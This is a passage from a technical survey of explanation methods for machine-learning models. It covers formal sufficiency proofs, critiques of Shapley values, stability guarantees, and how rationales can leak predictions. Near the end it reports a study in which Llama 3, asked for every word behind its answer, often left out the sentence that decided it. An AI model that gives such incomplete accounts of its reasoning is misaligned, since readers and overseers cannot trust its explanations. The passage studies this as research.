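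In one of the paper's examples, two wrong classes have budgets of 10 and 20. Freeing pixel 1 would use 2 and 8 of these budgets, pixel 2 would use 7 and 4, and pixel 3 would use 3 and 3. Finding the largest batch that fits within every budget is hard in general, so FAME calculates the largest share of any budget that each pixel would use and repeatedly frees the pixel with the smallest such share. These shares are 0.4, 0.7 and 0.3, so it frees pixel 3 and then pixel 1, which together use 5 and 11. Pixel 2 would bring the first total to 12, over the budget of 10, so it stays fixed.

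The bounds are loose when many pixels can change together, so FAME computes them for inputs in which only a limited number of pixels differ from x, frees a batch of pixels, and recomputes the bounds. Loose bounds never make a proof wrong, but they can prevent FAME from freeing a pixel that doesn't matter. The final set is therefore sufficient but may not be minimal. VeriX+, an earlier method that uses an exact verifier, can then remove the unnecessary pixels if the network is small enough.

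Boumazouza and colleagues compared the methods on small classifiers of handwritten digits and traffic signs. The digit images have 784 pixels, and the simpler digit network has two hidden layers of ten units. The table shows the average number of features in an explanation and the average time to find one.

| Network | VeriX+: size | VeriX+: time | FAME: size | FAME: time | FAME, then VeriX+: size | FAME, then VeriX+: time |
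|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, fully connected | 280 | 13.9 s | 225 | 8.8 s | 224 | 13.7 s |
| Digits, convolutional | 160 | 56.7 s | 122 | 5.6 s | 114 | 33.8 s |
| Traffic signs, fully connected | 313 | 56.2 s | 333 | 5.3 s | 333 | 9.3 s |
| Traffic signs, convolutional | 338 | 185.0 s | 322 | 7.4 s | 322 | 138.1 s |

FAME was faster on all four networks, and its sets were smaller on three. The exception was the fully connected traffic-sign network, although Boumazouza and colleagues describe FAME's explanations as consistently smaller. On that network, a single round of freeing features left a smaller set on average (243 features) than repeated rounds did (333). Since extra rounds can only free more features, these averages probably cover different images.

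Boumazouza and colleagues also applied FAME to a ResNet with two residual blocks and seven layers with weights, trained on CIFAR-10. Exact methods ran out of time or memory on this network. With 1,024 pixels and ε = 2/255, a single round of FAME freed an average of 5.5 pixels. Repeated rounds freed 476, leaving 548 in the explanation, and took about 32 minutes per image on a data-center GPU. The full procedure, which also tests the remaining pixels one by one, freed only 241 and left 783. They don't explain this drop, although the extra step should never reduce the number of freed pixels.

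A proof with such a small ε is much weaker than the word "sufficient" suggests. It shows that the class stays the same if the 548 pixels keep their exact values and every other pixel changes by less than 1 percent of its range, not that the network would recognize the object if those other pixels were black. If no change of this size can alter the prediction, even the empty set is sufficient, although the network used some pixels to classify the image. With a small ε, the explanation therefore shows more about where slight changes could alter the prediction than about which pixels the prediction was based on.

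### Using proofs to check other explanations

Evaluators can use sufficiency proofs as a ground truth for other methods. They fix the features in a rationale and use a verifier to search for an input that changes the prediction. For the two-out-of-three function at (1, 1, 1), the rationale {x₂} fails this check because (0, 1, 0) gives 0. Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva checked heuristic explanations this way. In *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) cite earlier findings that explanations from methods that only query the model were unsound. They concede that such tests are open to objection, because some of these methods are meant to rank features by importance rather than select a sufficient set.

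Huang and Marques-Silva therefore base their own test on rankings, arguing that an irrelevant feature should never outrank a relevant one. They call a feature relevant if it belongs to at least one abductive explanation, and irrelevant otherwise. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) points out that irrelevance is a demanding condition, because the feature must be missing from every minimal sufficient set.

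One of their examples is the function (x₁ AND x₂) OR (NOT x₁ AND x₃), which outputs 0 at (1, 0, 1). Fixing x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0 guarantees this output. No other minimal set of features does, so x₃ is irrelevant. If the value function averages the output over all values of the absent features, the Shapley values are −1/4 for x₁, −3/8 for x₂ and 1/8 for x₃. The irrelevant feature x₃ gets a nonzero value, but the smallest in magnitude.

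The order can also reverse. Consider a function of two binary features that returns 1 whenever x₁ = 1. When x₁ = 0, it returns 4 if x₂ = 0 and 0 if x₂ = 1. At (1, 1), the output is 1, and fixing x₁ is enough to guarantee it, so x₂ is irrelevant. The average outputs are:

| Known features | Average output |
|---|---|
| None | 1.5 |
| x₁ = 1 | 1 |
| x₂ = 1 | 0.5 |
| Both | 1 |

The only relevant feature, x₁, has a Shapley value of 0, because adding it first lowers the average by 0.5 and adding it second raises the average by 0.5. The irrelevant feature, x₂, has a Shapley value of −0.5, because adding it first lowers the average by 1 and adding it second changes nothing. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) describes a regression tree with the same pattern, and *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods* (2023) gives an example with more features in which an irrelevant one has the largest Shapley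 value in magnitude.

These calculations are exact, so better estimation would not change the ranking. Estimation adds further errors. Huang and Marques-Silva found that the rankings from SHAP, the standard software, almost never matched the exact ones.

However, the scores are also correct as averages. If x₁ is unknown, learning that x₂ = 1 lowers the expected output from 1.5 to 0.5. The dummy axiom doesn't apply to x₂, because x₂ affects the output when x₁ = 0. This is the disagreement Camburu identified between explanations of a neighborhood and explanations of a single point. Huang and Marques-Silva show that Shapley values with this value function can't be used to identify which features guarantee a particular decision, which matters because people often read the scores that way.

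### Changing the value function

The critics of Shapley values have changed their explanation of what goes wrong. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) calls the use of Shapley values in explainability fundamentally flawed and suggests that the calculation includes sets of features that should not count. *The Explanation Game – Rekindled* (2025) instead attributes the flaws entirely to the value function and keeps Shapley's formula.

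A value function that avoids them gives a set S the value 1 if fixing the features in S guarantees the prediction, and 0 otherwise. In the last example, every set that contains x₁ has the value 1, so the Shapley values are 1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂. For the function with three features at (1, 0, 1), only sets that contain both x₁ and x₂ have the value 1, so the Shapley values are 1/2, 1/2 and 0. For the two-out-of-three function at (1, 1, 1), each feature gets 1/3. Political scientists measure a voter's power in the same way, by how often adding that voter turns a losing coalition into a winning one.

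With this value function, a feature's score is 0 exactly when the feature is irrelevant. A feature gets credit only when adding it makes an insufficient set sufficient. The enlarged set then contains an abductive explanation, which must include the new feature, because otherwise the smaller set would already have been sufficient. Conversely, if a feature belongs to an abductive explanation, it gets credit when it is added last to the rest of that explanation. No negative credit can cancel this, because adding features to a sufficient set never makes it insufficient.

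*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) requires corrected SHAP scores to satisfy this equivalence and to work when classes have no natural numerical values. Ordinary Shapley values can fail the second requirement. If the 4 in the example were only a code for a class, recoding it as 2 would change the scores from 0 and −0.5 to 0.25 and −0.25, although the classifier would be the same. But when the output is a probability or a price, a user may want the scores to reflect its size. For such models, *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) counts a prediction as unchanged if it stays within a chosen tolerance.

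The corrected scores are harder to compute because each value of v now requires a proof. Huang and Marques-Silva argue that, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can compute scores consistent with feature relevance, even for a class of logical circuits whose ordinary Shapley values are easy to compute. The scores also leave out any influence that doesn't guarantee the predicted class. For example, a feature that raises the probability of that class from 50 to 99 percent gets no credit if the class can still change.

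### Proofs over inputs that never occur

Free features can take any values in Ω, including combinations that are impossible in practice. Suppose a loan model uses age and years of employment. To prove that an applicant's age of 20 is sufficient, a verifier must also check a 20-year-old with 30 years of employment. If the model changes its decision only for such impossible applicants, the explanation must include years of employment, although no real applicant of that age would get a different decision.

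A proof that a set of features is sufficient across all inputs also holds for realistic inputs, but the set may be larger than realistic inputs alone would require.

Relevance is less secure because it can change with the set of inputs assumed possible. In Huang and Marques-Silva's example, x₃ is irrelevant at (1, 0, 1) if all eight inputs are possible. But if x₃ were always the opposite of x₂ in real data, x₃ = 1 would imply x₂ = 0, so fixing x₁ and x₃ would also guarantee the output and x₃ would be relevant. The critics of Shapley values therefore also make an assumption about the inputs, similar to the one made in choosing between marginal and conditional value functions.

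FAME limits Ω to small changes around x. This keeps the inputs realistic in the sense that they look almost identical to x, but the proof then does not cover the larger differences between real images.

### Guarantees for revealing more features

A more modest guarantee covers only the cases where each feature outside the rationale is either masked or at its true value. Xue, Alur and Wong (2023), in *Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions with Multiplicative Smoothing*, call a rationale stable if the model makes the same prediction from the rationale alone as from the rationale plus any other features of the input. In their example of an unstable rationale, a vision transformer recognized a goldfish from the quarter of the image that SHAP ranked highest, but predicted "axolotl", a kind of salamander, when given one more patch.

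If Ω includes masked inputs, every abductive explanation is stable, because masking is one of the changes the proof covers. The table lists this guarantee and weaker ones for a rationale R.

| Guarantee | What can change outside R | How often the prediction must stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency over Ω | Features take any values in Ω | Always |
| Stability | Any number of masked features appear | Always |
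| Incremental stability with radius r | At most r masked features appear | Always |
| Soft stability at radius r | At most r masked features appear | In a measured share of cases |

Even ordinary stability is hard to check. If an image has 64 patches and the rationale contains 16, the other 48 can be included or left out in 2⁴⁸ combinations, or about 280 trillion. Xue and colleagues change the classifier so that they don't have to check every combination.

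Their method, multiplicative smoothing, makes many copies of the input and masks features in each, keeping each feature with probability λ. The smoothed classifier averages the original classifier's class probabilities over these copies. Revealing one more feature affects only the fraction λ of copies that keep it. A probability can change by at most 1 in each of those copies, so the average changes by at most λ.

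In the worst case, a new feature lowers the top class's probability by λ and raises the runner-up's by λ, which narrows the gap between them by 2λ. If these probabilities are p₁ and p₂ when only the rationale is visible, the prediction can't change within a radius of

r = (p₁ − p₂) / (2λ)

With λ = 1/8, p₁ = 0.8 and p₂ = 0.1, the radius is 2.8, so revealing one or two more features cannot change the prediction. The same formula with the probabilities for the whole input gives the radius for decremental stability, which guarantees that hiding up to that many features outside the rationale won't change the prediction.

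Xue and colleagues compute the average exactly, using a fixed set of 64 masks instead of all possible masks. They can do this because the argument requires only that each feature appears with probability λ, not that the features appear independently.

The largest possible gap is 1, so the radius can't exceed 1/(2λ). Certifying one extra feature therefore requires λ to be at most 1/2, and certifying four requires it to be at most 1/8. At λ = 1/8, each copy given to the classifier includes only an eighth of the features. Accuracy fell as λ decreased, and it fell more for ResNet-50 than for the two transformers tested. The guarantee also applies only to the smoothed classifier, so it doesn't help someone who needs to explain the original one.

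The certified radii are probably much smaller than the true ones. Xue and colleagues searched for combinations of patches that would change the smoothed classifier's predictions on 250 images, and often found none even with up to half of the image's patches. These failed searches suggest that the true radii are larger but don't prove it. SHAP tended to need the fewest features to reach a radius of 1 for both kinds of stability, and the gradient the most, although the differences were small.

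### Estimating how often the prediction stays the same

Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, define a rationale's stability rate at radius r as the probability that the prediction stays the same after adding a random set of at most r features. A worst-case guarantee would require that no such set change the prediction. They estimate the rate by sampling sets, running the model on the rationale plus each set, and computing the fraction of predictions that stay the same. The method works for any classifier and doesn't require smoothing.

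By a standard inequality, the estimate is within ε of the true rate with probability at least 1 − δ if

N ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

Here ε is an error tolerance, not a change to a pixel. For ε = δ = 0.1, N is 150, regardless of how many features the input has. If 135 of the 150 sets preserve the prediction, the estimate is 0.9, and one can be 90 percent confident that the true rate is at least 0.8.

Jin and colleagues give a second bound for certifying hard stability, their name for incremental stability. If all N samples preserve the prediction and N is at least ln(δ)/ln(1 − ε), then with confidence 1 − δ at most a fraction ε of the sets would change the prediction. For ε = δ = 0.1, 22 samples are enough, but the result still allows one set in ten to change the prediction. It therefore does not establish hard stability as they define it, which permits no exceptions.

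A rationale can have a high stability rate even when adding a single patch can change the prediction. In their images, the rationale contains 49 of 196 patches. Suppose adding one particular patch from the other 147 always changes the prediction. The rationale then has no incremental stability, but a random set of up to ten added patches includes that patch only about 7 percent of the time, so the stability rate at radius 10 is still about 93 percent.

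Jin and colleagues measured the rate on 2,000 ImageNet photographs and 10,653 tweets. For the image classifiers, rationales from LIME and SHAP had higher rates than those from Integrated Gradients and another gradient-based method, and all four methods had higher rates than random selections. For RoBERTa, a language model, the methods' rates were hard to distinguish. Similar-looking rationales could have very different rates.

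Mild smoothing, with λ of at least 0.5, usually raised the rate with little loss of accuracy. One reason is that smoothing multiplies an effect that depends on t objects by λᵗ. In the study room example, with λ = 1/2, the score 3·book + 2·desk·lamp·book becomes 1.5·book + 0.25·desk·lamp·book. The interaction shrinks to an eighth of its size, so adding the desk and lamp to the rationale {book} changes the score much less.

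### Stability of the selection itself

So far the rationale has stayed the same while other features appeared. Another kind of stability asks whether the method would select the same features after a slight change to the input. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Interpretation Faithfulness for Vision Transformers*, build this into their definition of a faithful vision transformer. The transformer divides an image into patches and gives each patch an attention score. It is faithful if two conditions hold for every image within a distance R of the original:

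- The two sets of top-k patches share at least a fraction β of their members.
- The two distributions of class probabilities differ by at most γ, on a chosen measure of divergence.

With k = 10 and β = 0.8, at least eight of the top ten patches must remain. The second condition is necessary because attention scores can change a lot while keeping the same order, and this may change the prediction.

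To meet these conditions, Hu and colleagues add Gaussian noise to the image, remove it with a diffusion model (an image generator trained to turn noise into pictures), and pass the result to the transformer. They repeat this and combine the results. The noise makes similar images harder to tell apart. For noise with standard deviation σ, the Rényi divergence of order α between the noisy versions of two images at distance R is αR²/(2σ²). No later processing can increase it, so this value also limits the divergence between the outputs. With enough noise, the limit is too small for the top patches or the predicted class to change beyond what the definition allows.

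In the experiments, an attacker changed each pixel by up to 8/255 to disrupt the network. Maps from Transformer Attribution, a method that combines gradients with relevance scores, correctly classified 76 percent of ImageNet pixels as object or background with the noise treatment and 73 percent without it. Because the standard is the object's outline, this shows only that the maps still cover the object under attack.

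Kurek, Trejter and colleagues (2025), in *[Re] Improving Interpretation Faithfulness for Vision Transformers*, repeated the ImageNet experiments and confirmed the main trend. The treatment raised pixel accuracy from 73 to 77 percent and made classification more robust. But with the raw attention of DeiT, another vision transformer, pixel accuracy fell from 66 to 60 percent.

The reproduction did not match the original figures for several older methods. For example, GradCAM's overlap with the object was 0.42 instead of 0.58. Kurek and colleagues also noticed that most neighboring methods in the original results are exactly 0.02 apart on every segmentation measure, a pattern their own results did not show. They could not explain the difference. They were told by the original team that the public code was outdated, but never received a newer version.

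They dispute three other claims:

- **The proofs.** One theorem fails in a borderline case and needs a strict inequality. They found the proof of the main theorem insufficient and offered a replacement. As printed, the replacement requires the noise to be below a threshold, but its own proof requires the noise to be above two thresholds, so the inequality points the wrong way.
- **Efficiency.** Hu and colleagues call the treatment fast, at 0.32 seconds per noisy copy. In the reproduction, it increased the running time of one segmentation test from about 1 hour to 10, with only two copies per image. Hu and colleagues mention 100,000 copies as an example, which at their own speed would take almost nine hours per image.
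- **The word "faithful".** Kurek and colleagues would call the result a robust vision transformer, because the definition concerns only stability.

### Why a stable explanation can still be wrong

The objection to the word "faithful" is correct. A method that highlighted the top left corner of every image would have perfect top-k overlap, whatever the network did. If the X-ray network relied on a timestamp in another corner, the explanation would be stable and wrong on every image. A correct explanation should also change when a small change to an image makes the network switch from one cue to another. A method that kept the selected features the same would hide the switch.

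Stability under revealed features depends on the model, but a bad rationale can still be stable. Xue and colleagues note that selecting every feature is trivially stable, because no features are left to reveal. Adding useless features to a stable rationale also leaves it stable. For x₁ OR x₂ at (1, 1, 1), the rationale {x₁, x₃} is stable even though x₃ does not affect the output. Abductive explanations must be minimal, so none could contain x₃.

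Default predictions cause a similar problem. If a network outputs "negative" unless it detects a watermark, masking any part of an image without a watermark leaves the output unchanged, so even a random rationale is stable.

An abductive explanation is more informative in this case. If the free pixels can take any value, they could form a watermark, so the explanation must fix enough pixels to prevent this wherever the network can detect one. These fixed pixels lie in the empty areas that Zhou and colleagues include in their joint effective region. But if each pixel can change by only 2/255, the free pixels may be unable to form a detectable watermark, in which case the empty set is sufficient.

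## Rationales that reveal the prediction through the choice of features

In models like Lei and colleagues' rationalizer, a selector chooses features and a predictor receives only those features. Because the selector has access to the whole input, its choice of features can convey the prediction even when their values don't. Researchers call this label leakage, or encoding. Restricting the predictor's input therefore doesn't guarantee that the values of the selected features are sufficient for the prediction.

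Suppose an input has three features, each 0 or 1 with equal probability. The label equals x₃, while x₁ and x₂ are pure noise. The selector shows only x₁ when the label is 1 and only x₂ when it is 0:

| Input (x₁, x₂, x₃) | Label | What the predictor receives | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1, 1) | 1 | x₁ = 0 | 1 |
| (1, 1, 1) | 1 | x₁ = 1 | 1 |
| (0, 1, 0) | 0 | x₂ = 1 | 0 |
| (0, 0, 0) | 0 | x₂ = 0 | 0 |

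The predictor can ignore the values and answer 1 whenever it receives x₁. It is always right, so the rationale appears perfectly sufficient. But the value of x₁ does not help predict the label, which is 1 half the time whatever x₁ is. The label depends only on x₃, which the rationale never shows.

### Why joint training rewards leakage

*Have We Learned to Explain?* proves that this behavior can be the best solution to the training objective. Suppose the input determines the label, there are at least as many features as classes, and the objective penalizes each selected feature, as INVASE's does. The best solution then selects at most one feature per input, because each class can be assigned a different feature and the predictor can identify the class from which feature is selected. If the labels are uncertain, different selections can represent different probabilities.

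L2X has no such penalty, but its limit on the number of features can have the same effect. When L2X could select only one of the 784 pixels in an image of a handwritten digit, its predictor was still right 96.0 percent of the time, compared with 97.8 percent for a network that saw the whole image.

To detect leakage, the researchers proposed EVAL-X, a separate predictor trained on random subsets of the features. Because these subsets don't depend on the input, the predictor can't learn a code based on which features are present. If trained perfectly, it would give the true probability of each label given the visible values. The researchers also trained their own selector, REAL-X, against such a predictor. As a control, they used BASE-X, which is trained like REAL-X except that its selector and predictor are learned together. The table shows accuracy on the digits.

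| Method | With its own predictor | With EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| L2X, one pixel | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

L2X's accuracy under EVAL-X is close to the 10 percent expected from guessing. On chest X-rays with two possible labels, its accuracy fell from 75.0 to 54.0 percent, again near chance.

The drops for the other methods are harder to attribute to leakage alone. EVAL-X keeps each pixel with probability 1/2 during training, so its training inputs usually contain about 392 pixels and almost never only a few. It may therefore estimate probabilities poorly for small selections. INVASE also selected much the same pixels for every digit, so its choice of pixels could convey little about the prediction. The researchers found that EVAL-X agreed with separate predictors trained for each subset, but that check is practical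 only when there are few features.

EVAL-X can also fail to show that a method left out an important feature. In the first of the three switch tasks, L2X usually left out the switch and REAL-X always selected it, yet their accuracies under EVAL-X were 68.4 and 68.6 percent. The area under the ROC curve differed more, at 0.742 for L2X and 0.774 for REAL-X.

### Leakage from explaining a single class

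Attribution methods without a learned selector can also leak the prediction. *Don't be fooled* (Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath, 2023) examines methods whose scores depend on the class the user asks about, including LIME, SHAP, GradCAM and Integrated Gradients. Selecting the k highest-scoring features favors evidence for that class and hides evidence against it.

Suppose a disease has a prior probability of 50 percent. One sign triples its odds, and another, independent sign divides them by three, so a patient with both signs has a 50 percent chance of having the disease. A one-feature rationale for "disease" shows only the first sign, which alone implies a 75 percent chance of disease, while a rationale for "no disease" shows only the second, which alone implies a 75 percent chance of no disease. If the method explains each patient's true label, the rationale always makes the correct answer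 look more likely than the full record does.

Jethani and colleagues found this pattern in heart recordings, retinal photographs and hospital discharge summaries. In all three data sets, for many methods that explained the true label, an evaluator like EVAL-X predicted that label better from the method's top features than from the whole input. They prove that methods without access to the true label cannot produce this result on average if the evaluator's probabilities are exact. Two such methods slightly exceeded the full-input score, which gives an idea of the evaluator's error. The excess was larger for the methods that used the true label, so this error probably does not explain all of it.

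Explaining the predicted class instead of the true one removes this advantage on average, but the rationale can still make an individual prediction look too certain. Jethani and colleagues therefore propose SHAP-KL, which computes Shapley values with a different value function:

v(S) = −KL(P(y | x) ‖ P(y | x_S))

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. A subset scores well if it leads to nearly the same probabilities as the whole input, including those of the classes the model did not predict.

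Methods based on the whole distribution had a modest advantage when the other methods explained the predicted class. They were clearly ahead on the retinal photographs, but on the other two data sets the confidence intervals of the best methods of each type overlapped. SHAP-KL can also hide useful information. For the patient with two conflicting signs, it gives each sign a score of 0 because the disease is as likely with both signs known as with neither, though a doctor would probably want to see both. Jethani and colleagues accept that explaining a single class is useful when the question concerns that class, such as which parts of a molecule help it stop bacteria from growing.

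### A formal definition

Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, define leakage for any method that selects features. Let v be the selected set and a the values of its features. Let E_v be 1 if the method selects exactly v for an input, and 0 otherwise. The explanation encodes if, for some group of selections and values that occurs with positive probability,

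P(y | x_v = a, E_v = 1) ≠ P(y | x_v = a)

The left side is the probability of y given the values shown and the fact that the method chose to show them, while the right side is the probability given the values alone. In the opening example, when the selector shows x₁, the probability of y = 1 is 1 on the left side and 1/2 on the right. If the goal is to explain a model instead of the data, y is the model's prediction rather than the true label.

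An explanation encodes only if the visible values leave some doubt about whether the method would select those features, and resolving that doubt changes the probability of y. An explanation that always selects the same features therefore never encodes, even if those features are uninformative.

By this definition, an abductive explanation proved over all possible inputs cannot leak the model's prediction. The selected values already guarantee the prediction, so knowing why the method selected them adds no information about it. A proof that covers only tiny changes around one image does not rule out leakage, because the same values may lead to a different prediction in a very different image.

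Leakage can occur even when the selected features are predictive. Suppose a, b and c are each 0 or 1 with equal probability. The label matches a with probability 0.9 when c = 1, and matches b with probability 0.9 when c = 0. A selector shows a when c = 1 and b when c = 0, but never shows c. Given only that a = 1, the probability of label 1 is 0.7, the average of 0.9 and 0.5. Given also that the selector chose a, which reveals that c = 1, the probability is 0.9.

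*Have We Learned to Explain?* gives an example in which troponin, a blood marker of heart injury, can determine whether a heart scan or a chest X-ray is more useful for predicting death. A rationale that shows only the more useful image omits troponin, even though the choice of image depends on it.

### Which scores detect leakage

Puli and colleagues call a score a weak detector of encoding if no explanation with the highest possible score encodes. They call it a strong detector if every explanation that doesn't encode scores higher than every one that does.

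ROAR is neither. In the example with a, b and c, it removes a when c = 1 and b when c = 0. The remaining input contains no information about the label, so the encoding explanation gets the best possible score. The same holds for a version that deletes the selected features instead of masking them. Puli and colleagues call this version FRESH, a name that usually refers to a rationale model with a separately trained selector and predictor.

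EVAL-X, scored by the average log-probability of the label given the selected values, is a weak detector but not a strong one. STRIPE-X adds a penalty for leakage:

STRIPE-X = EVAL-X score − α · E[I(E_v; y | x_v = a)]

The mutual information I measures how much the selection reveals about y beyond the visible values. It is zero on average exactly when the explanation doesn't encode. Estimating it requires a classifier that predicts from the visible values, with and without the label, whether the method would select v. The table gives the exact scores for the example, using natural logarithms and α = 20, the value in Puli and colleagues' experiments.

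| Features shown | Encodes? | EVAL-X | Mutual information | STRIPE-X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| c, with a or b according to c | No | −0.33 | 0 | −0.33 |
| a or b according to c | Yes | −0.44 | 0.10 | −2.48 |
| Always a | No | −0.61 | 0 | −0.61 |
| Always c | No | −0.69 | 0 | −0.69 |

EVAL-X ranks the complete explanation first, as a weak detector should. But if the user allows only one feature, EVAL-X ranks the encoding explanation first. STRIPE-X ranks the encoding explanation last. An explanation that doesn't encode cannot score below −H(y), where H(y) is the entropy of the label. For two equally likely labels, this limit is −0.69, so a lower score shows that an explanation encodes, if the estimates are accurate.

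The proof that STRIPE-X is a strong detector requires a large enough α, and how large depends on the explanations being compared. At α = 20, a mutual information of 0.001 lowers an explanation's score by only 0.02, which may leave it above explanations whose choice of features does not reveal the prediction. But a very large α would magnify small estimation errors. A strong detector also does not necessarily rank explanations by usefulness. In the table, showing only c scores higher than showing a or b, although c alone carries no information about the label.

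One test used images made of two color patches and two photographs of cats or dogs, where one color patch determined which photograph set the label. An explanation that shows only the relevant photograph is encoding, because the choice of photograph depends on the hidden color patch. ROAR gave this explanation the same score as the complete explanation. EVAL-X scored it at −0.41, higher than the −0.61 for always showing the same photograph, while STRIPE-X scored it lower, at −0.87 against −0.61. REAL-X, limited to one patch, chose the encoding explanation for every image. Training REAL-X against a separate predictor therefore prevents arbitrary codes but not every form of leakage.

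*Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) shows that words can also leak a prediction while scoring well on EVAL-X. The researchers selected words from film reviews by how strongly each word is associated with the label a model predicted. They used no other information about how the model made its predictions. With ten words per review, EVAL-X reached 83.7 percent accuracy, above the study's cutoff for detecting leakage.

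Puli and colleagues also tested explanations written by the language model Llama 3. Each review had the form "My day was <adjective> and the movie was <adjective>", followed by either "that is it" or an instruction to reverse the adjectives. They asked the model for the sentiment about the movie and for all the words it had based its answer on. For its five most common selections of words, the STRIPE-X score was −2.78, far below the limit of −0.69.

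On more than 70 percent of the data, Llama 3 listed the adjective that described the movie but omitted the second sentence, which determined which adjective applied. Because the adjective is relevant, a reader might find the list convincing and never learn about the reversal. This is good evidence that asking for a complete rationale does not guarantee getting one, though it comes from one older model and one artificial kind of review.

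### Faithful in form but misleading

Jacovi and Goldberg (2021), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, argue that a rationale can mislead even when it is the predictor's only input. The selector may already have determined the class, but readers assume that it summarizes the text and that the predictor then makes the decision.

One experiment tested whether a second network could recover a rationale model's decisions from only the positions of the selected words. On film reviews, where guessing is right half the time, the network recovered 69.1 percent of the decisions of Lei and colleagues' model and 54.2 percent of those of FRESH, whose parts are trained separately.

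As Jacovi and Goldberg acknowledge, this doesn't show that the predictors used the positions. The positions may also repeat information that the words already convey, which is not leakage under Puli and colleagues' definition. Chance-level performance would not rule out leakage either. In the example with a, b and c, the position reveals only c, which doesn't help predict the label by itself, but the position and the value together reveal more about the label than the value alone.

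A selector can also produce misleading rationales from readable words. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a review that calls a film about Iran's history interesting and says the writer was "only disappointed" by its length. The selector might associate "Iran" with negative reviews, while its training on human rationales discourages it from selecting that word. It can then select "disappointed" whenever "Iran" leads it to class a review as negative. The predictor outputs "negative", and the error looks to the reader like an innocent misreading of "disappointed" rather than a prejudice about Iran.

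In their alternative, the predictor first classifies the full text. A selector then looks for words that support the decision, and the predictor must give the same answer from those words alone. The selector can no longer influence the decision, and accuracy doesn't suffer. Because the predictor also trains on randomly selected words, training doesn't reward it for learning a code based on positions.

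Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that this makes both hidden codes and dominant selectors impossible. They are right about which component makes the decision, but the rationale can still leak the prediction. If the predictor classified the full review as negative because of "Iran", "disappointed" could still pass the final check, which shows that a word supports the decision but not that it caused it. Jacovi and Goldberg don't promise a complete list of causes, so readers should treat such a rationale only as supporting evidence.

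### Does Tree-of-Evidence rule out leakage?

In *Tree-of-Evidence*, Nnamdi, Marteau and colleagues (2026) make a similar claim for a method that predicts outcomes such as death in hospital from medical records of a patient's first 24 hours in intensive care. The method selects hourly windows of measurements and short passages from radiology reports. They write that separating the selector from the predictor ensures that the model cannot "cheat" by using information it has not selected.

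The predictors first learn from complete records, and their weights then stay fixed while the selectors learn to rank the evidence. For each patient, a search adds one piece of evidence at a time, keeping the eight best sets at each step. Let P be the probability that a set of K pieces gives to the class predicted from the full record, and P_full the probability from the full record itself. With the settings in the experiments, the search maximizes

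P + (1 − |P_full − P|) − 0.05K

Fixing the predictors' weights prevents them from learning a code from the selector. But the search uses the prediction from the full record, so its choice of hours can depend on evidence outside those hours. Suppose a patient has one alarming hour and one reassuring hour. The search can select the alarming hour if the prediction from the full record is death, and the reassuring hour if it is survival. Someone who knew how the search works could then learn more from the choice of hour than from the measurements in it, which counts as encoding under Puli and colleagues' definition.

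The second term is meant to prevent selections that make the model look overconfident, but at these settings it only removes the reward for overconfidence. When P exceeds P_full, the first two terms always add up to 1 + P_full. If P_full is 0.6, one piece of evidence with P = 0.95 scores 1.55, which is higher than the 1.50 for two pieces that match 0.6 exactly. Large errors were not typical in practice, though, and with five pieces the average difference from the full model's probability was 0.04.

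With five pieces of evidence, the AUROC for predicting death in hospital was 0.800. With a single piece it was 0.783, and with the full record it was 0.806. These figures do not show that the selected evidence is enough by itself, because the predictors also receive findings from the patient's latest chest X-ray and electrocardiogram, which the method doesn't count as selected evidence. The predictors were also trained only on complete records, so blanked-out hours are out-of-distribution inputs.

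Nnamdi and colleagues report sufficiency, comprehensiveness and agreement with the full model, but they do not test for leakage. One could test for it with STRIPE-X, using the full model's predictions as y and including the X-ray and electrocardiogram findings among the visible values. Even if the test detected leakage, the guarantee that the predictor uses only what it receives would still hold, because that guarantee does not restrict what the search may use to choose the evidence.
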